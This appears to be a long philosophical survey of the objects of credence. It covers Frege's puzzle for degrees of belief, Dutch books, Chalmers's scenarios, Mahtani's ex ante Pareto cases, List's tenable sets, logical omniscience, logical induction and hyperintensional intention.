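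The diagnosis has a limit. Elga and Rayo point out that if we describe the choice situations too finely, an access table becomes a mere list of dispositions. Suppose Lewis had pointed in a new direction every time someone asked him for north, with no connection to where he was or which route he took. We could still write a row for each occasion, but no row would help us predict what he did next. We would have little reason to say that he believed anything about where north was, though he would probably still have believed that Princeton had a railway.

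## Different degrees of belief in one fact under two names

Suppose Anna is fairly confident that Orwell is a writer, but allows that he might be a politician who paid someone else to write his book. She also thinks it just possible that Blair, her shopkeeper, writes in the evenings. We might put her credence that Orwell is a writer at 0.8 and her credence that Blair is a writer at 0.1. On the usual view, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and determine which bets she regards as fair, so we can ask more precisely whether a rational person could have Anna's credences.

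### One number for each proposition

List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, sets out the orthodox framework, which has three parts:

- There is a set Ω of possible worlds, exactly one of which is actual.
- A proposition is a set of these worlds, as on Stalnaker's view, and *p* ∪ *q* contains the worlds where at least one of *p* and *q* is true.
- A probability function Pr assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1. Pr(Ω) = 1, and Pr(*p* ∪ *q*) = Pr(*p*) + Pr(*q*) whenever *p* and *q* have no world in common.

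A probability function assigns only one number to each proposition. If Kripke is right about names, "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" express the same proposition in this framework, and its probability can't be both 0.8 and 0.1. So the framework fails to describe Anna's degrees of belief, rather than counting them as irrational. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the framework also can't describe a mathematician who is certain of Fermat's Last Theorem but only fairly confident of the conjecture, because both are then the one necessary proposition, Ω.

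We could assign credences to sentences instead. But if a sentence must have the same credence as the proposition it expresses, two sentences that express the same proposition must still have the same credence. If it needn't, we have to find other rules for how credences in different sentences constrain one another, or a person could assign any numbers she liked.

### A sure loss

The argument that Anna is irrational uses bets. If her credence in a claim is 0.8, she regards 80 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A bookmaker who knows about the pen name can exploit this:

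1. Anna pays him 80 cents for a bet that pays her a dollar if Orwell is a writer.
2. He pays her 10 cents for a bet on which she owes him a dollar if Blair is a writer.
3. If the man is a writer, she wins a dollar on Orwell and loses a dollar on Blair. If he isn't, neither bet pays out.
4. Either way, she has paid 80 cents and received 10, so she is 70 cents worse off.

Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person regards as fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. They usually take it as a sign that her credences are irrational.

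But "whatever happens" covers only worlds in which Orwell is Blair. These may be all the worlds there are, but Anna could not have discovered that by thinking alone. The bookmaker profits from a fact that he knows and she doesn't, like someone taking bets on a race he has already watched. Even a perfectly rational bettor would lose to him. A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only when the bookmaker needs no information that the bettor lacks. If Anna bought a bet on "It is windy and rainy" for 80 cents and sold one on "It is rainy and windy" for 10 cents, she could foresee the loss as well as he could.

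The argument also undermines the framework it was meant to defend. The bookmaker can set up the bets only because Anna will pay 80 cents for one and sell the other for 10. If prices reveal credences, she has two different credences about one man, and the orthodox framework can't represent them.

### Chalmers on what credences are about

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers argues against referentialism about credence, the view that the objects and properties a credence concerns determine what it is a credence in. On that view, Anna's credences about Orwell and Blair would have the same object. *Probability and Propositions*, an earlier version of the paper, tests the view against the Bayesian rule that if someone learns *E*, her new credence in *H* should equal her old credence in *H* given *E*.

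One test uses characters from *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. Utterson knows that Dr Jekyll has property P. He also knows that one in ten people with P have schizophrenia, but that nine in ten people with both P and another property, Q, do. So his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia is 0.1, and his credence that Jekyll has it given that Jekyll has Q is 0.9. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, so on the referentialist view Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q, and under the rule he should raise his credence to 0.9. But he clearly should not, because he has no idea that Jekyll and Hyde are the same man.

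The other test shows the rule working well when we don't assume referentialism. In the 1980s, somebody calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote comic letters to two small newspapers in California. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, but in 1998 the literary scholar Don Foster found that the letters closely resembled the work of an obscure poet, Tom Hawkins. Chalmers simplifies the story by supposing that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and that the resemblance had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if Pynchon was. The rule then gives:

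Pr(Hawkins | resemblance) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

This is a natural account of how Foster made his discovery. But if Tinasky was Hawkins, a referentialist has to say that "Tinasky is Hawkins" and "Tinasky is Tinasky" express the same proposition. Foster was certain of that proposition before he read anything, so the calculation can't begin at 0.5.

A referentialist might reply that probability theory is an idealisation. It already assumes that people are certain of every logical truth, so perhaps it also assumes that they are certain of every true identity. Chalmers answers that even perfect reasoners in Utterson's or Foster's position could not have worked out the identities. The proposed idealisation would also require omniscience. We can introduce the name "Fred" for the truth value of any sentence. If the sentence is true, "Fred is the value True" is a true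 identity, and an ideal person would have to be certain of it. She would then be certain of every truth and have no use for probabilities.

Guise theorists have a better reply. They can say that Foster had credence 1 in the proposition under one guise and 0.5 under another. Chalmers objects that we would then need a separate probability function for each guise, and that standard theory has no rule for how evidence acquired under one guise should affect credences under another. He thinks a single function that assigns probabilities to guise-proposition pairs would work better. But then credences attach to these pairs, which depend on more than the objects and properties concerned.

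A guise theorist could accept the pairs and still call the proposition alone the object of belief. Chalmers concedes that the remaining dispute is partly about terminology. *Can Bayesianism Solve Frege's Puzzle?* (Fitts 2020) denies that we can learn anything about the puzzle from Bayesian considerations. The Tinasky calculation shows that we must assign probabilities to something finer-grained than the man and the property. It doesn't settle whether to call that a content or a content under a guise, so it doesn't refute Salmon's account of belief reports.

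Chalmers proposes that the objects of credence are sets of epistemically possible scenarios. In the ordinary sense, something is epistemically possible for a person if it might be true for all she knows. Each of Chalmers's scenarios is a complete way for the world to be that also specifies who the thinker is and what time it is for her. Scenarios must include this information because someone could know every objective fact about a perfectly symmetrical universe and still wonder which of two identical twins he was.

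To find the set for "Orwell is a writer", we imagine giving Anna a complete description of each scenario, without ordinary names like "Orwell". The set contains the scenarios for which she should have confidence 1 that Orwell is a writer if the description is correct. In one scenario, the author of *The Road to Wigan Pier* and the man who sells her bacon are two people, and only the author writes. Given that description, she should conclude that Orwell is a writer and Blair isn't. "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" therefore correspond to different sets, and an ordinary probability function can assign 0.8 to one and 0.1 to the other.

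This test assumes a flawless reasoner, so "3 + 7 = 10" holds in every scenario, as does anything else that pure reasoning could establish. Chalmers's proposal helps with Anna's case, but not with that of a mathematician who doubts a provable theorem.

### People under names

The Orwell example comes from Anna Mahtani's *The objects of credence* (2024), where the person with the two credences is called Tom. Mahtani argues that claims about credence are opaque because a credence is about an object under a designator (a name or description). In *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), a summary of the book, she gives three kinds of reason for this view, relating to betting and choice, omniscience, and the Bayesian rule for learning. She also considers adapting guise theory to credence, and argues that every version either makes credence claims opaque or faces serious problems.

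Much of the book is about what follows for people who use credences to make decisions. One example concerns the ex ante Pareto principle in welfare economics. According to the principle, we shouldn't choose a policy if some alternative gives somebody better prospects and nobody worse ones. A person's prospects are her expected welfare, calculated with the decision-maker's credences. Mahtani sets out the problem in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*.

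Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. She has a single dose of a medicine that both need. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4, and none gives 0. The receptionist calls to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but she doesn't know which is which, so she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. She can give the whole dose to whoever arrived first or split it between them. Alice has an even chance of being Ms Smith, so her expected welfare under "first come, first served" is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Ms Smith is certain to get the dose, so her expected welfare is 10.

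| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, "first come, first served" is better for both, and the principle rules out splitting the dose. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, splitting is better for Ms Jones, and the principle rules out neither policy. Yet the patients are the same two people, and Penelope has the same information in each case.

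We can construct such cases whenever the decision-maker is uncertain about something. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa. One description picks out Chris if the coin landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and a second description picks out the other person. A policy that gives 10 units to Chris on heads and to Dom on tails gives each of them prospects of 5, but it gives the person under the first description prospects of 10 and the person under the second prospects of 0. A follower of Salmon might deny that Penelope's credences depend on names, but Mahtani thinks we could state a version of the problem using Salmon's three-place relation.

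We could repair the principle by saying that one policy is better than another if it comes out better under at least one way of naming everybody. Mahtani shows that this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. The rough reason is that, with a suitable lottery, we could introduce descriptions that are each equally likely to pick out any member of the population. Everybody's prospects under these descriptions would equal the average, so the policy with the higher expected total would always come out better. Mahtani prefers to require that a policy come out better under every way of naming everybody. This is the supervaluationist reading, named after a theory of vagueness that counts a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise.

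Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, agrees that the ex-ante Pareto principle needs some restriction. Suppose one policy is certain to give Alice 1 unit and Belinda nothing, while another gives each of them slightly less than half a unit. The principle doesn't favour either policy. But if we call the women Ms Smith and Ms Jones without knowing which is which, each can expect 0.5 units on average under the unequal policy, so the principle recommends it. Uncertainty about surnames can't justify giving everything to Alice. Mahtani's requirement avoids this result because the unequal policy is worse for Belinda.

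Luc Bovens thinks her requirement also blocks reasonable uses of the principle. Suppose a full dose has a benefit of 1 and half a dose has a tiny benefit, ε. If we toss a coin for the dose, Alice and Belinda each have an expected benefit of 0.5, so both would prefer the toss to splitting the dose. But we can also call whoever would win the toss Ms Lucky and the other patient Ms Unlucky. Ms Unlucky's expected benefit is 0 if we toss the coin and ε if we split the dose, so the toss isn't better under every way of naming the patients. Introducing these two names is therefore enough to stop the principle from supporting a fair lottery.

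In *Replies to commentators*, Mahtani (2024) accepts that her version of the principle will often fail to apply where we would expect it to, but she keeps it because she thinks the original is incoherent.

The original principle does need some rule about names, but Mahtani's seems too strict. "Ms Unlucky" picks a woman out by what the lottery gives her, so her prospects under that name are just her outcome. It would be natural to exclude such names. But that would also exclude "Ms Smith" when Penelope is considering "first come, first served", because Penelope can tell from the name who gets the dose. The same name would be harmless if she were considering a coin toss. We would have to decide which facts about people may enter into their prospects. Mahtani calls this a moral choice and doesn't want the principle to depend on one, but Bovens's lottery suggests that we can't avoid it.

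### Building worlds from sentences

Christian List shows how Anna's credences can obey the ordinary laws of probability if we change what counts as a world. He borrows his method from the theory of how groups combine their members' judgements. It starts with a set L of sentences that also contains the negation of each sentence. For Anna we need only L = {O, ¬O, B, ¬B}, where O is "Orwell is a writer" and B is "Blair is a writer".

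**Decide which sets of sentences are tenable.** A set is tenable for Anna if, roughly, she can't establish that the sentences in it conflict. List imposes four conditions:

- No set containing just a sentence and its negation is tenable.
- Every subset of a tenable set is tenable.
- The empty set is tenable.
- We can extend any tenable set to a tenable set that contains one member of each sentence–negation pair.

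L has 16 subsets. Seven contain a sentence and its negation, so they are untenable. The other nine can all be tenable for Anna, including {O, ¬B}, since she can't find any conflict between "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is not a writer".

The four largest tenable sets, {O, B}, {O, ¬B}, {¬O, B} and {¬O, ¬B}, serve as worlds. Each contains an answer to every question that L can express. List interprets them as what Richard Pettigrew calls personally possible worlds, those that a person hasn't yet ruled out.

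If the content of a sentence is the set of worlds that contain it, then the content of O contains the worlds {O, B} and {O, ¬B}, while the content of B contains {O, B} and {¬O, B}. These sets differ, so they can have different probabilities.

A distribution of credence over the worlds can be any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The table gives one distribution that fits Anna and shows what she would win or lose on her two bets.

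| World | Anna's credence | Result of the two bets |
|---|---|---|
| {O, B} | 0.08 | loses 70 cents |
| {O, ¬B} | 0.72 | wins 30 cents |
| {¬O, B} | 0.02 | loses $1.70 |
| {¬O, ¬B} | 0.18 | loses 70 cents |

Her credence in O is 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8, and her credence in B is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. She can't foresee a sure loss because she leaves open a world where she wins. Her expected gain in cents is (0.72 × 30) − (0.08 × 70) − (0.02 × 170) − (0.18 × 70) = 0, so the bets are also fair given her credences.

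Anna's credences still constrain one another. At most 0.1 of the 0.8 she gives to O can go to the world where Blair is also a writer, so at least 0.7 must go to {O, ¬B}, a world where Orwell and Blair are different men. If we add the sentence "Orwell is Blair" to L, her credence in it can therefore be no higher than 0.3. Someone who thought it more likely than not that they were the same man couldn't coherently have Anna's other two credences.

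Her friend Ben knows that they are the same man, so {O, ¬B} and {¬O, B} are untenable for him. That leaves two worlds, {O, B} and {¬O, ¬B}, so O and B have the same content for Ben, and he must give them the same credence. List can also compare the two friends, since every set tenable for Ben is tenable for Anna, but not the reverse. If Anna finds out about the pen name, she will rule out the worlds Ben has already ruled out, and her credences in O and B will have to become equal.

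### "Writer" and "author"

List thinks it plausible that a person who assigns different credences to "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author" is irrational, because the two sentences are transparently equivalent. The example works only if she uses "writer" and "author" as synonyms, since some people reserve "author" for those who have published a book. If she does, we want a theory that allows credences of 0.8 in "Orwell is a writer" and 0.1 in "Blair is a writer", but doesn't allow those credences in "Orwell is a writer" and "Orwell is an author".

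The four conditions don't guarantee this. Let A be "Orwell is an author", and put A in place of B throughout. The conditions allow us to count any set as tenable unless it contains both a sentence and its negation. So {O, ¬A} can be a world, and with the numbers in the table, credences of 0.8 in O and 0.1 in A are coherent. If we declare {O, ¬A} and {¬O, A} untenable, the two credences must be equal, but then we have stipulated the contrast ourselves.

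The contrast has to come from how we interpret tenability. List suggests counting a set as tenable if the person is unable, or currently unable, to establish that it is inconsistent. Anna can't establish this for {O, ¬B} without evidence about the pen name, but a competent speaker can establish it for {O, ¬A} by thinking about what the words mean. So List's reading gives the right result, provided "able" refers to what she could work out from what she already knows, rather than what she has noticed. Mahtani asks what rationality would still require if tenability depended on a person's whims, and the answer seems to be very little. Someone who treated "writer" and "author" as independent would be coherent by her own standard, and we would have no grounds to criticize her.

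Mahtani also doubts that the fourth condition fits List's reading. A person may be unable to see that the axioms of arithmetic conflict with the denial of some complicated theorem, so the set containing the axioms and that denial should be tenable. The condition then requires a tenable world that contains this set. But if L includes every line of a proof of the theorem, any world containing the set must contain a mistake simple enough for her to see, as must any world that separates the sentences about Ann and Cy.

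List allows L to be small and contain only the sentences a person is considering, which suggests an answer. Before she has seen the proof, its intermediate lines aren't in L, and nothing obvious rules out the world. Once she considers them, they are in L and she can rule it out. This is a reasonable description of learning from a proof, but it makes coherence depend on which sentences she has thought about, so she could avoid criticism by thinking about very few. List doubts that credences are the best way to model real people's beliefs, and he claims only that agents like Anna can be rational by their own lights.

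We can use the bookmaker to check the original contrast without relying on the person's own standard. He has to know about the pen name to take money from Anna with bets on Orwell and Blair. But if someone has a credence of 0.8 in "Orwell is a writer" and 0.1 in "Orwell is an author", he needs only to understand English as well as she does to take her money.

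## Whether an ideal believer must treat logical equivalents alike

Having different credences in logically equivalent sentences seems even harder to excuse than treating "writer" and "author" differently, because a bookmaker can exploit the difference by reasoning alone. But if the bookmaker needs a week to work out that two sentences are equivalent, it is less clear that the bettor is irrational for not knowing it.

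### A short proof

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, logically equivalent sentences express the same proposition, so they have the same credence by definition. If credences attach to sentences instead, we have to prove that logically equivalent sentences A and B have equal credences. Two laws of probability are enough to prove this. The first is that every logical truth has probability 1. The second is that when X and Y can't both be true, the probability of "X or Y" is the probability of X plus the probability of Y.

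1. "A or not B" is a logical truth, and A and "not B" exclude each other, so P(A) + P(not B) = 1.
2. "B or not B" is a logical truth, and B and "not B" exclude each other, so P(B) + P(not B) = 1.
3. Therefore P(A) = P(B).

Line 2 requires very little of a believer, but line 1 is demanding. If A is the sentence about Ann and B is the sentence about Cy, line 1 requires her to be certain of "A or not B" and to treat A and "not B" as incompatible before she has done any reasoning. So the proof assumes logical omniscience. It doesn't apply to someone who is certain only of the logical truths she has recognised, and who adds credences only when she has recognised that two sentences exclude each other.

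We therefore need a reason to accept the laws. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) considers the two best-known arguments for them, one from sure betting losses and one from accuracy. The accuracy argument scores a credence by its distance from the truth, counting a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0. A standard method adds up the squared distances, so lower scores are better. Here are the scores for someone with credences of 0.8 in A and 0.1 in B, and for someone who gives both sentences the average, 0.45.

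| What is the case | 0.8 in A, 0.1 in B | 0.45 in both |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are true | 0.85 | 0.605 |
| A and B are false | 0.65 | 0.405 |
| A is true, B is false | 0.05 | 0.505 |
| A is false, B is true | 1.45 | 0.505 |

Only the first two rows are logically possible. In both, the equal credences are more accurate than hers, so she would do better with them whatever the facts are. But if she hasn't noticed that A and B are equivalent, she has no reason to ignore the third row, where her own credences do far better. Like the betting argument, this one depends on which possibilities we count.

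### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers hold that an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth, though nobody actually is. Richard Foley objected that we could equally call knowing every empirical fact an ideal, and nobody thinks a person is less than ideally rational for not knowing how many stars there are.

David Christensen replies with an example. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't put the two together. Cherry knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but not that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. If we removed every mistake like Kelly's, we would end up with logical omniscience, but Cherry still wouldn't know that Kelly is near a cub.

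Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, supports the same contrast with the example of a deceiving demon. If the demon gives you false experiences of the world, you can be mistaken about almost everything and still be rational. But if he makes it seem to you that contradictions are true and that a conjunction can be false when both its parts are true, he has damaged your rationality. Smithies's explanation is that experience justifies our empirical beliefs, whereas a logical truth justifies belief in itself. Everybody therefore has justification to believe every logical truth, although most of us can't use it.

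An ideal of rationality might apply even to people who can't meet it, despite the objection that we can't be required to do what we can't do. Smithies points out that patients with the Capgras delusion can't help believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, yet we still call the belief irrational. Christensen writes that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". Ideals in chess and morality may also be beyond any human being.

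Christensen describes a bet that poses a harder problem. Suppose he has proved a fairly complicated theorem and checked the proof several times. It would still be foolish for him to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Yet if he ought to be certain of the theorem, he should regard the bet as a sure way to win a nickel. Smithies answers that ideal standards require Christensen to take the bet, but ordinary standards require him to refuse it. On Smithies's account, both standards rank the options the same way, but ordinary standards exclude those Christensen can't choose on the basis of good enough reasoning.

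This means that someone's credences can get closer to an ideal believer's without that person reasoning any better. Suppose a list contains fifty theorems and the negations of fifty other theorems, all so complicated that you can only guess which are which. Someone who guesses boldly and happens to be right has credences closer to an omniscient person's than someone who gives every formula 0.5, but only the cautious person is reasoning well.

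Even so, the ideal may be wrong for an agent who never makes a mistake. Suppose she has good evidence that her coffee contains a drug that makes people botch proofs without noticing. The evidence is misleading, since the drug doesn't affect her. Several philosophers think she should still lose some confidence in her theorems, and it would seem dogmatic not to. Smithies holds that such evidence can stop a person from using her justification but can't take it away. On that view, an ideal agent would ignore the evidence about the drug, which is hard to believe.

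The ideal is also unhelpful to anyone whose beliefs are already inconsistent. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such a person is committed to believing everything.

### Before the reasoning is done

Ian Hacking (1967) described someone who knows two premises, and knows that a valid rule leads from them to a conclusion, but does not know the conclusion because he hasn't thought of putting the premises together. Kelly is in this situation. Hacking concluded that the betting argument should consider only losses that occur in every possibility the person hasn't yet ruled out.

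Pettigrew defends this choice by asking which worlds matter when we call a decision irrational. If only the actual world mattered, every unlucky bet would be irrational. Counting only metaphysically possible worlds is still too harsh on Anna, who can't yet rule out that Orwell and Blair are two men. For the same reason, counting only logically possible worlds is too harsh on a person who hasn't had time to do the logic. Pettigrew therefore counts the personally possible worlds, a notion List borrowed for Anna's case.

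Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". A person who hasn't looked at the structure of C leaves open all eight combinations of truth values. Any credences are then coherent, even a lower credence in C than in A. Once she sees that C is "A or B", she can rule out four combinations. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B exclude each other, it must equal the sum.

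The same method applies to equivalent sentences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in the sentence about Ann and 0.5 in the sentence about Cy. She gives 0.4 to both being true, 0.3 to both being false, 0.2 to only the Ann sentence being true and 0.1 to only the Cy sentence being true. When she works out that the sentences are equivalent, she rules out the two cases in which only one is true and scales up the other two so that they sum to 1. Her credence in each sentence becomes 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Reasoning has changed her credences just as evidence would. If she had divided her credence differently among the four cases, the same starting credences in the two sentences could have led to anything from about 0.56 to 1.

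Haim Gaifman (2004) proposed that a reasoner must respect only the logical connections she can establish using the limited set of sentences available to her. She may therefore treat two equivalent sentences differently if every proof linking them uses sentences outside that set. Pettigrew prefers not to assume that we always reason within a fixed language.

Pettigrew uses I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information to argue that these proposals don't excuse a person who never bothers to reason. Take a first-year logic student who has a credence of 0.6 that Peirce's Law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. She can pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is. If she doesn't check the formula, she takes the bet, and her expected gain is (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 50) = 10 cents. If she first draws up a truth table, she will bet only if it shows that the formula is a logical truth,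 so her expected gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30 cents. Checking is therefore worth 20 cents to her, and if she values the effort of drawing up a four-row truth table at less than that, it is irrational not to do it.

The account applies to accuracy as well as money. On this account, we are stricter about simple logic because seeing that "not A" follows from "neither A nor B" takes almost no effort. A logic teacher likewise has less excuse than her students for doubting the same law, because the reasoning is easier for her. We only need to estimate how much effort the reasoning would take a particular person, not draw a boundary between obvious and difficult equivalences.

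The claim that a person must be certain of whatever is true in all her personally possible worlds still faces a problem, because she may not have realised that something is true in all of them. Pettigrew replies that this can't happen, because her own thinking must have ruled out the worlds where it is false. But she may have ruled them out in stages. Suppose that on Monday she eliminates every world where sentences 1 and 2 differ in truth value, on Tuesday every world where 2 and 3 differ, and so on up to sentence 10. Sentences 1 and 10 then have the same truth value in every remaining world, so her credences in them must be equal. Yet, like the person Hacking described, she may never have combined her results.

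Personally possible worlds can represent what someone has worked out, but not whether she can use all of it at once. Schwarz thinks a realistic theory would stop assuming that a person can instantly access everything in her mind. He isn't sure we could drop that assumption without describing how her mind stores information.

### Different ideals

Pettigrew thinks that an agent with unlimited computing power and memory should be logically omniscient, because reasoning takes her no effort. Evidence may still be hard for her to get, so she needn't know how many stars there are. Smithies thinks that the student who isn't yet certain of Peirce's Law is reasonable by ordinary standards. They agree with each other on both cases, but disagree about whether the student falls short of a rational ideal and we excuse her, or doesn't fall short at all.

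The difference shows up if we change how much effort is required. Suppose that Cherry could find out where Kelly is by glancing out of the window. On Pettigrew's account she may then be irrational not to look, just as the student may be irrational not to draw her truth table. That seems right as a judgement about what to investigate, but it leaves out a fault in how Kelly's beliefs fit together. She already has all the information she needs to reach her conclusion, and the fault is there even if putting her beliefs together would have taken a lot of effort. Christensen and Smithies are right that logical mistakes are special in this way, although it doesn't follow that everyone who hasn't yet done the reasoning can be criticised.

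Some philosophers use "idealisation" in another sense, to mean a convenient falsehood. Ecologists, for example, use equations in which the number of animals varies continuously, although animals come in whole numbers. If certainty about logic is merely an idealisation of this kind, the proof that P(A) = P(B) does not imply that anyone should be equally confident in A and B.

Another drawback of the ideal of complete omniscience is that no computer could meet it, even with unlimited time, because no mechanical procedure can decide for every sentence of first-order logic whether it is a logical truth. We might therefore look for a reasoner that keeps calculating and does as well as any procedure can.

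### Probabilities that come together

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner of this kind in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day it assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as arithmetic, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. We can treat the probabilities as prices. If sentence A has a probability of 0.7 today, a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true costs 70 cents, and anyone may buy or sell at that price.

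A trader is a rule for deciding how many tickets to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the prices if, over time, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can satisfy the criterion, though theirs is much too slow for practical use.

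Suppose that A and B are sentences of arithmetic, and that the process will prove them equivalent on day 1,000. If their prices stayed at 0.7 and 0.5 for ever, a simple trader could exploit the difference:

1. Every day it sells a ticket on A for 70 cents and buys a ticket on B for 50 cents, which leaves it with 20 cents.
2. Before day 1,000, it may turn out that A is true and B is false. The trader would then owe a dollar for each day's trade and collect nothing, a loss of 80 cents a day. So it never risks more than about $800.
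3. From day 1,000 on, the only outcomes left are those in which both tickets pay or neither does. All its past and future payments cancel out, and it keeps 20 cents for every day it trades.

Prices fail the logical induction criterion if a trader can make unlimited gains from them while risking only limited losses. A trader can do this if a gap between the prices of two provably equivalent sentences keeps coming back, however small it is. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore give such sentences probabilities that agree in the limit.

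A reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion may assign different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences on any particular day, because it will still meet the criterion if we change its probabilities in any way for finitely many days. For example, it could assign 0.9 to "0 = 0 and 1 = 1" and 0.2 to "1 = 1 and 0 = 0" for the first million days.

The criterion requires more when equivalences follow a pattern. Suppose a simple program produces a new pair of provably equivalent sentences each day. As the days go by, the prices of the two sentences in each new pair must get closer and closer. The reasoner must come to respect the pattern before it has the proofs, even if they take far longer to find.

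Logical induction is a middle position, because it lets a reasoner be uncertain about provable equivalences but requires them to approach omniscience about these over time. It specifies precisely what this uncertainty must be like in the long run. But we criticise people for what they believe now, and we can't use logical induction to judge whether someone's current beliefs are irrational, because it allows any prices, which represent degrees of belief, for the first million days.

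### A perfect reasoner without the concept

Logic and computing power may still not be enough to make a believer treat logical equivalents alike. Suppose a perfect logician believes that her soup is hot. This is logically equivalent to the claim that her soup is hot and either contains cysteine or doesn't. If she has never heard of cysteine, an amino acid, she can't believe the longer claim, and further reasoning won't give her the concept. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün 2025) gives a similar example, in which a person intends to keep to a vegan diet but doesn't intend to avoid cysteine, because she has no idea what it is.

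Defenders of omniscience can accept this. Smithies limits the requirement to propositions whose concepts the person grasps, or would grasp if she were ideally rational. The last clause presumably ensures that someone who doesn't understand "not" is still bound by the laws of logic. It doesn't affect the logician, since a person can be ideally rational without knowing any chemistry.

The example doesn't refute the proof that logical equivalents have equal probability. The proof compares two credences, and the logician has no credence in the claim about cysteine. If an ideal believer can lack concepts, she need not believe everything logically equivalent to what she believes, but it can still be true that she never has different credences in logical equivalents.

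Stalnaker could reply that the logician already believes the content of the longer sentence but doesn't know what the sentence means. That reply is better here than it was for the mathematician who wonders about Goldbach's conjecture, because the logician doesn't understand one of the words. But it is still odd to say that she has a belief about whether her soup contains cysteine, and Berto's account of topics avoids that implication. Either way, missing concepts can explain a difference in attitude only when one sentence has vocabulary that the other lacks, so they can't explain a difference in attitude toward "windy and rainy" and "rainy and windy", or toward the sentences about Ann and Cy.

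### Wanting and intending

Belief might be unusually strict, since its job is to fit the facts and equivalent sentences fit the same facts. A familiar example about wanting seems to show that other attitudes are looser:

1. You want your headache to go away.
2. A headache can go away only if you have one. So your headache goes away if and only if you have a headache and it goes away.
3. So you want to have a headache and for it to go away.
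4. So you want to have a headache.

The argument goes wrong somewhere, but not necessarily in exchanging equivalents to reach line 3. The step to line 4 assumes that anyone who wants two things together wants each of them, which isn't always true. You may want to buy a house and sell your old one without wanting to sell it if the purchase falls through. Similarly, you can want a course of events in which a headache ends without wanting the part in which you have it. The headache example therefore shows that wanting differs from believing, since anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts. It doesn't show that a rational person can want one of two equivalents without wanting the other. The same doubt arises about an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which you have a duty to phone your sister but supposedly no duty to phone her and be self-identical. Saying that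 you have the second duty is strange, but it may not be false.

The case is stronger for intention. Philosophers have long accepted that a person can intend to have a tooth filled, know that it will hurt, and not intend the pain. The pain is a consequence of the filling and not equivalent to it. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that intentions can also differ between equivalents that the agent knows to be equivalent:

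- **The dental patient.** Without treatment he will certainly lose his teeth, and with it he has an even chance of keeping them. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance. He doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance.
- **The taxpayer.** She intends to pay her taxes. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, but she doesn't intend that her taxes be spent on ceremonies.
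- **The ticket clerk.** Each train's number encodes its platform and hour of departure. A customer asks for train (2;13) and the clerk intends to sell her a ticket for it. He knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he isn't trying to sell a ticket for a particular platform or time.

None of these people lacks information or has failed to reason. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the first two cases by what the agents think they control. The patient can improve his chances but can't control the risk that remains. They conclude that treating logical equivalents alike is perhaps defensible as an idealisation for knowledge and belief, but not for intention.

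In their formal theory, an agent intends something only if it is true in every outcome that would fulfil her intentions and helps solve the problem she is working on. The clerk's problem is which ticket to take from the pile, and the platform isn't part of that problem.

The cases of the taxpayer and the clerk do not quite show that intentions distinguish logical equivalents, because the monarch could have spent the money on roads and the railway could have numbered its trains differently. We can test what the clerk intends by asking whether he would have failed if train (2;13) had left from platform 1. He wouldn't have, so he doesn't intend the platform. But this test relies on a situation in which the two descriptions aren't equivalent, so it can't be used on logical equivalents. The patient's case is more troublesome because anyone who understands chances can see the equivalence at once.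 Perhaps his real intention is to raise his chance of keeping his teeth from nothing to 50%, which isn't equivalent to losing them with a 50% chance. But people describe their intentions in his way, and it would be harsh to call him irrational for accepting only one of the two descriptions.

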